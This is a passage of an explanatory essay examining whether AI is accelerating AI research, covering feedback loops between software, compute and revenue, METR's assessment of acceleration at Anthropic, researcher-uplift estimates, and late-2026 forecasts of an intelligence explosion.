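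Growth in compute can keep software progress exponential even when software feedback alone would fade. Suppose r = 0.8, AI does all the research and compute grows by 30% a year. If AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows about 2.9-fold a year, by the formula rn/(1 − r). If experiments are the bottleneck and research effort can grow only as fast as compute, the formula is rn, and efficiency still grows exponentially, but by about 23% a year.

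Gundlach and colleagues' findings strengthen the case for feedback through revenue, even though they weaken the case for feedback with a fixed supply of chips. If large models gain more from each new algorithm, buying chips makes past research more valuable and also allows more new research.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the loops by measuring the strength of each as a percentage response. If 1% more training compute makes models good enough to earn 1% more revenue, which then pays for 1% more compute, that loop has a strength of 1. The $10 billion company's loop has this strength because its earnings per chip are constant. In a market filling up, 1% more compute might bring only 0.3% more revenue, and growth from this loop alone would slow.

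The loops can still sustain growth together when each is too weak to do so alone. In a hypothetical example, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.3, and a third loop, in which companies spend revenue on chips for research, adds 0.15. The total is 1.05, slightly above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. At exactly 1, growth would be exponential, and below 1 it would slow down unless money came in from outside.

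Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that external investment pays for most of their spending. The rapid growth in compute so far therefore shows that investors expect large returns. It would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop if the companies' own revenue had paid for it.

This loop is also much slower than one that runs through software, because companies have to build data centres and find the power for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time it takes to build more. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to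 about 2035. Growth would then be slower than exponential even with enough money. Local opposition could add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

In the long run, the size of the economy limits spending on AI. One AI company can outgrow the economy by taking customers from others, but total spending on AI can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. The loop could continue beyond that point only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

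## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI makes research faster, and shortages of chips, data and time don't cancel the gain, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. By autumn 2026 they very probably were, at least at Anthropic. It is harder to show that AI was the reason, because a company whose computing power starts to grow fivefold a year instead of threefold will get better models sooner whether people or AI write its code.

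A rise in the growth rate would be evidence for the feedback loop if faster growth in compute, staff or data didn't explain it. The rise should also begin after AI took over a good part of the research and be largest at the companies that depend on AI most.

### Progress sped up once before coding agents

From 2019 to 2024, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. In more recent data it has doubled about every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI also found that, starting in early 2024, leading models gained points on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly twice as fast as before.

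AI is very unlikely to have caused that earlier change. Anthropic didn't release its coding agent until a year later, and its best model in March 2024 could only complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A more likely cause is that developers were finding new ways to train models, such as rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. The pace of AI progress has therefore nearly doubled before with little help from AI, so we can't conclude from the size of a second increase alone that AI caused it.

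The first signs of a second speedup, in early 2026, were weak. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have been about 8.5 hours, well inside that interval.

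The same uncertainty affects the longer trend much less. Over two years, an increase from 4 minutes to 5 hours means doubling every 3.9 months, and an increase to 66 hours means doubling every 2.4 months, both much faster than doubling every seven months.

Claude Mythos Preview then seemed to make six months of progress in two on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations. The score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals, since the model was roughly on trend compared with models from all companies. Anthropic could also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger network, and a company can't make such a jump every few months. Or AI might have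 made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd thought a fluke, catching up or extra compute was a more plausible explanation for the jump than faster researchers, because the best estimates at the time of how much AI sped up researchers were too low to explain it. He suggested watching whether the next one or two big models were also above the trend.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR's staff spent at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They didn't try out the company's unreleased models themselves.

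Their main measurement is how fast Anthropic's models gain points on AECI. Since October 2025, the models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, or about two years of earlier progress per year. If the old rate was equivalent to a tenfold yearly gain in effective compute, the new rate is equivalent to a yearly gain of about 80-fold.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
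|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it only covers the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

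Much of the new evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them.

Adding these models raised the estimated pace of progress. If Mythos Preview had been a lucky jump followed by a return to the old trend, adding them should have lowered it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had given a figure of about 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added the newer internal models and got 1.9. The difference is small compared with the interval, so this is modest evidence for a lasting change.

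The possibility that Anthropic was catching up is harder to dismiss. If its progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models also suggests that Anthropic was catching up, although METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so a comparison across companies would understate its progress.

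All these figures describe well-specified tasks, with a clear goal and a gradable result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of the tasks, so further gains are hard to measure. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. It could even be larger there, because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

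### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised its pace about 1.8-fold. The evidence is consistent with this, but also with a true acceleration of only 1.3-fold, half of it due to AI, in which case AI has raised the pace 1.15-fold.

METR reached its guess partly by ruling out the most obvious alternative, that training compute started growing faster. It is confident this did not happen, which also rules out Todd's suggestion of one unusually large training run. Before the assessment, METR had reasons to expect no great acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress depends on compute, so progress could speed up a lot only if some other input grew remarkably fast, as the amount of work done by AI agents did.

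Ruling out compute still leaves other possible causes besides AI. METR thinks that such causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause later. This more gradual change is plausible, since most of the increase in Anthropic's code output came in 2026. But if so, the date of the acceleration is poor evidence that AI caused it.

The interviews don't establish whether AI caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Brinsa reports that another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Those who described AI's role said it mostly assists people, although they saw early signs that it could soon make important contributions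 to model training by itself.

The assessment's most striking number, a speedup of about 12 times reported by the company's staff, is also one of its least reliable. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The figure is the average answer from October, and it is double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and programmers have overestimated their gains from AI before.

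Still, the uplift would be large even if staff exaggerated it considerably. In the spring, they reported an uplift of about 4 when the other evidence suggested 1.5 to 2.5. If they exaggerated by the same proportion in October, when they reported 12, their real uplift was between 4.5 and 7.5. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make overall progress about 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast. The correction is crude, but it shows that METR's estimate doesn't depend on the figure of 12 being accurate.

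Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approaches the same question from the other side. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had seen only the public version. She asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

1. If better algorithms and larger training runs each supply half of all progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
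2. If experimental compute and labour matter equally, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so researcher uplift has to be between 4 and 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore 10.

The last step means that a fixed amount of help from AI can't sustain a doubled pace. Suppose research effort had to triple every year to keep progress at its old pace. At twice that pace, a company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one, so its effort has to rise ninefold a year. If its staff and chips still supply only a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year, on top of the initial speed-up.

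Cotra finds it notable that her estimate of 10 is close to the staff's 12. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the polls are very unreliable and her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. Her estimate also conflicts with Anthropic's view in April that a sustained doubling would need an uplift of about 40. If Anthropic were right, AI could not be the main cause of a twofold acceleration, since even the staff's estimates are far below 40. METR's findings therefore add to Greenblatt's doubts about the April figure.

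The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from OpenAI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November report in which OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. OpenAI relies heavily on AI for its research, and many of its employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace at another leading company, one would expect a clear acceleration at OpenAI too.

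Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its staff worked, so much of the benefit may not have reached a finished model yet. Anthropic's models might also be better research assistants, or its staff might use them better. But a simpler explanation is that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. OpenAI's result is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's twofold figure to the whole industry.

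### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the information METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't see most of METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

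Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

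METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. It also disclosed that a team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. There is no sign that any of this changed the result. A bigger problem is that even the people who saw the hidden evidence could plausibly interpret it in several ways, and METR's team disagreed among themselves. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, which METR itself describes as very uncertain.

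The same applies to METR's view of the next 12 months. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress. Economists can only guess at these bottlenecks in their models, so this would be important evidence. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

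### Could new training methods have caused a temporary rise?

Some sceptics think the acceleration comes from training methods that companies have only recently begun to use on a large scale. A new method is cheap to expand at first because companies start out spending almost nothing on it. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, spending on it can't grow faster than the budget, and progress slows again.

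Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for a model's initial training and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Each year, the compute for initial training triples and the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold.

| Year | Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Growth in total compute during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3.1-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 3.2-fold |
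| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 3.7-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 10,000 | 4.9-fold |

In the first two years, the company benefits from a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while its total compute grows hardly any faster than before. Anyone looking only at the total would rule out compute as the cause of the faster progress. By year 4, reinforcement learning uses more than half of the compute budget. If the budget then returns to tripling every year, reinforcement learning can no longer grow tenfold a year, and the rapid gains stop.

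This explanation fits the acceleration of 2024 well, when AI gave researchers little help, and it could account for much of the acceleration in late 2025. It is less convincing for 2026. METR received figures for the training compute used in each area, including reinforcement learning, so it was well placed to notice such a shift. It also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, whereas progress from a method with few easy gains left should have begun to slow.

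Both explanations can be true at once. AI agents make it easier to build the practice tasks and grading programs used in reinforcement learning, so AI may have helped companies expand its use faster. A speedup caused by AI could still be temporary if AI took over much of the research in one burst and little more after that.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable, includes a test for acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's work on research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

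In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the twofold threshold.

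On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Anthropic called this assessment uncertain.

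The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. But the announcement adds little evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of progress. It shows that the company with the best view of the data expects AI to do so soon and takes that forecast seriously enough to put it in a legal filing. The company's reasons, like METR's, are mostly not public.

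### Why one change of slope isn't enough

Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, that doesn't establish what kind of growth comes next. On an index like AECI, exponential growth in capability appears as a straight line. If the line bent upward once and then stayed straight, growth would still be exponential, but at a higher rate. Faster-than-exponential growth would appear as a line that keeps getting steeper.

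The next table shows three ways progress could continue after a year at twice the old pace. The old pace is 10 points a year, chosen for illustration.

| | Points in the last slow year | First fast year | Following year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rise | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting rise to a new pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Continuing acceleration | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

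All three rows are identical up to the end of the first fast year, which is roughly where Anthropic stood in October 2026, so a twofold speed-up this year fits each row equally well. It could lead to a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one, as in the last row and as Linch (2026) warns in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*.

The data are too noisy to show whether the pace changed within the past year. With a whole year of scores, METR could only estimate that the new pace was between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old one. A steady rise from 1.5 to 2.3 times the old pace during the year would be very hard to distinguish from a constant 1.9 times. Another year of equally good data would probably reveal a rise from 2 to 4 times the old pace, but it could easily miss a rise from 2 to 2.3 times, which would matter a great deal if it continued for a decade.

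Another problem with the time horizon is that it could grow faster than exponentially without any help from AI in research. Todd reports that many people expect this, arguing that a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks should also be able to handle tasks that take months. One reader objected that junior programmers who can manage a project of several weeks can't necessarily lead one that lasts for years. If the expectation is right, though, the time horizon would grow faster because skills carry over to longer tasks, even if the pace of research hadn't changed.

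Algorithmic efficiency would be a better test. If it grew by a larger percentage each year while compute and staff grew no faster than before, and AI's contribution explained the difference, that would be direct evidence that feedback was accelerating progress. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company removed them, along with other figures.

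## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

METR measured Anthropic's pace while the company was hiring people and buying chips. Testing directly whether the feedback could sustain itself would require a company to stop adding staff and chips, which no leading company is likely to do. Researchers instead estimate each link in the loop separately and multiply the results.

### Three links in the loop

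Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the company's research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if this product is above 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

They set the returns to research, r, at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. With these values, each ECI point has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research 15% more productive.

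Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they estimated it roughly from the past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives:

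1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

By this estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it has a large effect. Each 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. In the long run, growth would be about two and a half times as fast as it would be from growth in staff and chips alone, but it would slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

### How easily the answer changes

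The answer reverses if r is above about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. It also reverses if research effort grew twelvefold over the 16 points instead of fourfold. The table gives the loop's strength for three of their estimates of r.

| Growth in research effort over 16 ECI points | r = 0.96 | r = 1.26 | r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
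| 4-fold | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 12-fold | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.91 |

In the middle row, a fourfold uplift counts as a fourfold increase in research effort, but research also needs compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold. The staff's estimate was probably too high, but even if it was right, the top row is a better guide.

Averaging over the whole period could also cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by only 1% each, because early coding agents were not much use. To reach a fourfold total, the last eight must have raised it by about 18% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note, METR (2026) calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the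 most uncertain relationship in the model.

### Does the twelvefold uplift settle it?

In quick, informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12. That figure covers labour only, and by Greenblatt's formula it amounts to a 3.9-fold increase in research effort, well short of the roughly 12-fold increase required. The required increase has also risen, because the models have kept improving. If they had gained another 10 ECI points by October, research effort would have to be about 55 times its level of February 2025.

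The change between the two polls is a better measure. Reported uplift tripled between March and October. If the models gained 10 ECI points in that time, which is only a guess, each point added about 12% to labour and 6% to research effort, both below 15%. Exaggeration also affects this comparison less, as long as people exaggerated by the same proportion both times.

OpenAI got much lower estimates by asking a different question. It asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the uplift is about 1.7. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute, which implies an uplift of only 1.3 by Greenblatt's formula. These answers may understate AI's total help, since researchers may dislike giving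 up colleagues or may have assumed they could still use older models. But they are very hard to reconcile with an uplift of 12, even allowing for differences between the companies.

### An estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without asking staff about their productivity. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the term equals AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by γ (gamma), the proportional increase in copies of a model that would be worth as much as a one-point gain in ECI. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, or roughly 15% to 30% more copies per point.

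Cunningham and colleagues had no data on AI's share of research spending, but OpenAI's figures allow a crude estimate. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. If we again assume that a researcher costs $3,000 a day, and that experiments cost twice as much as staff, as in Ho and Whitfill's split, AI labour made up about 6% of research spending in August and 21% in October. With r at 1, the strength of the loop rose from about 0.1 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

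Both values are well below 1, but by this measure the loop more than tripled in strength in two months. For researchers at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 worth of AI a day, the same calculation gives 0.7 to 1.4. The true values are probably lower, because AI use is again valued at list prices and some of it may be wasteful.

AI labour's share of the research budget can't keep rising for long. If γ is 0.15, the loop stays just below the threshold even when AI labour takes up the entire budget. If γ is 0.3, the loop passes the threshold when AI labour takes up about half. Newer estimates of γ would therefore be very useful, and researchers outside the companies could produce them.

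### A calibration from growth rates

Acceleration can last only if the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) both exceed 1. In October 2026, Tadepalli tested these two conditions using growth rates instead of reported uplift.

Efficiency returns are the same as Tadepalli's r of 1.07, just above the threshold. Capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks and how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli infers them from METR's time horizon:

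1. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, and better software accounts for about 46% of that growth.
2. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon brings about 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach.
3. Software progress alone therefore shrinks the share of work that only people can do by about 69% a year.
4. Comparing this with the growth of research staff, and using a σ of 0.61, gives capability returns of 3.45.

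To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data behind them are noisy and mostly describe the past. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Acceleration sustains itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

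A weakness of the capability estimate is that METR chose its tasks to test AI models, not to represent a laboratory's work. If real research contains more long tasks than METR's set does, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. But at the low end of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, capability returns are still about 1.4.

A more serious problem is that the model omits experimental compute. If experiments on a fixed stock of chips have a 45% weight in research, as in Greenblatt's formula, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.6.

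This result is close to Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6, but they estimate how much AI has contributed so far, with people still doing much of the work. Tadepalli estimates how growth would behave after AI has taken over nearly all the work. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today and still pass the threshold later.

### How large and how fast?

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They varied the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research (r), and the distance between today's software and its ultimate limits. Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a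 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten.

A simpler calculation shows why ten years of progress is so much harder to achieve than three. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, and ten years is about 33 doublings. Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes one month, the fast end of Eth and Davidson's guess.

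| r | Time for ten doublings | Time for 33 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 months | 54 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 33 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 8 months |

A large initial speed-up that lasts is enough to produce three years of progress in ten months, without any acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year requires r to stay above 1 while software improves about ten-billion-fold, and software may reach its limits before then. In the last row, the 33rd doubling would also take less than nine hours, far too short for a doubling that needs a large training run.

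### The case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very fast AI progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself without human help. But he doubts this would lead to runaway growth unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

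His estimate is lower than Cunningham and colleagues', but it doesn't require an unusual theory. Their formula gives a shortfall of 5 to 11 times if the uplift in the spring was 1.5 to 2.5, the range the evidence best supports, and if Greenblatt's formula is used to convert that uplift into research effort. But the shortfall may be shrinking quickly. The crude estimate from OpenAI's spending is 2.4 to 5 times by October.

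Naam also argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026 imply that its agents completed, without help, 80% of research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's coding tasks that would take a person three hours. The gap is real, but some of it may arise because researchers step in for reasons other than failure.

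Newer data weaken the conclusion that AI is not close to doing research alone. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. They also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than the March agents achieved on tasks half as long. This suggests that the time horizon for real research more than doubled in seven months. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its current length. Progress is uneven, however. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

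Naam also observes, more convincingly, that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, so each doubling of AI use went with about 7% more experiments. Better-chosen experiments could each reveal more. The small increase may reflect a shortage of chips rather than poor work by the agents, but that shortage would also weaken the feedback loop.

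Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, challenges the assumption that more AI researchers make progress much faster. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps less and less with hard problems, and the gains are logarithmic at best. The forecasts that predict an explosion assume much more:

| Assumption | Increase in the pace of research when a team grows from 1,000 agents to a million |
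|---|---|
| Logarithmic gains | 2-fold |
| λ = 0.7 | 126-fold |
| λ = 1 | 1,000-fold |
| λ = 1.4 (Chan and colleagues) | about 16,000-fold |

If Naam is right, past estimates of r are a poor guide to automated research because they come from human teams. Copies of one model probably think more alike than people do. If λ and β were both 0.7 for people, r would be 1, but if the copies' similarity lowered λ to 0.35, r would fall to 0.5.

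But Naam's evidence is about teams of agents working on the same hard problem, and an AI company has many separate problems. He accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. The experiments also hold the model fixed, but in the feedback loop each generation of agents is better than the last. λ is probably lower for AI agents than for people, but logarithmic gains across all of AI research would be surprising.

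Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made that claim hard to defend. The article also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress could still accelerate if AI labour grows fast enough to compensate.

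### The case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are improving themselves but expects much of the gain from each round to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He attributes most of the loss to the narrow range of work AI can automate and the difficulty of using many agents at once.

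Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set. Lambert says the best researchers instead make many ideas work together without making the model worse at other things. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for designing neural networks automatically, but says it never changed his own job.

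A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to run into the same problem. He says people will also keep deciding which projects get expensive compute, though he considers this minor friction.

Friction can slow growth without changing its shape. If every round of improvement loses 30% of its effect, growth can still be exponential. The shape changes only if the losses get worse as the effort grows. Lambert thinks they do, which in the Jones model means a low λ or a low σ.

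Even then, linear growth in algorithmic efficiency would be an extreme result. With β near 1, it would require AI labour to add almost nothing and staff and compute to stop growing, but Lambert expects companies to increase training compute massively. His prediction is more plausible on a scale like the ECI, where AI has improved roughly linearly while effective compute grew exponentially. On that reading, he predicts that exponential growth will continue without speeding up.

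The evidence since March is mixed for Lambert's argument. TasteVal suggests that AI can design experiments well, which is a broader skill than improving a single score. But it doesn't test whether AI can combine many changes in one large model, where he expects people to remain essential.

### Forecasts from November 2026

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update was unanimous that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Ege Erdil, lead author of *Estimating Idea Production*, was much more cautious in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that month. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces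 AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

One disagreement is about research judgement. According to Tadepalli, superhuman research judgement plays an important role in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but neither calibration directly models it. If AI's judgement stays at the human level, those forecasts become much less convincing.

Cunningham and colleagues cite arguments, including a 2025 essay by Erdil and others, that a lack of high-quality data could also hold back AI's capabilities. If AI needs years of experience in each field, it could automate AI research long before it surpasses experts in medicine or management.

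The forecasters may also interpret Anthropic's acceleration differently. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But compute was still growing, so the acceleration doesn't show what AI could do with a fixed number of chips.

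That uncertainty matters less for the AI Futures Project's dates than it seems to, because they could prove right even with a loop strength below 1 if compute keeps growing and automation gives research a large one-time boost. Erdil still sees a one in five chance of the explosion that Naam and Lambert consider unlikely.

Earlier forecasts also varied widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that collected forecasts of whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

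### Could only some abilities accelerate?

The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine AI's value to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

Broad capabilities might accelerate less, or not at all, if each efficiency gain improves them less than the one before. In this example, the response column shows the percentage rise in broad capability for each 1% gain in efficiency.

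| Year | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Response of broad capability | Gain in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 0.25 | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 16-fold | 0.125 | 1.4-fold |

Efficiency, measured by the compute needed to train a model, grows faster than exponentially. But broad capability, measured by AI's usefulness in other work, grows exponentially, at a constant 41% a year.

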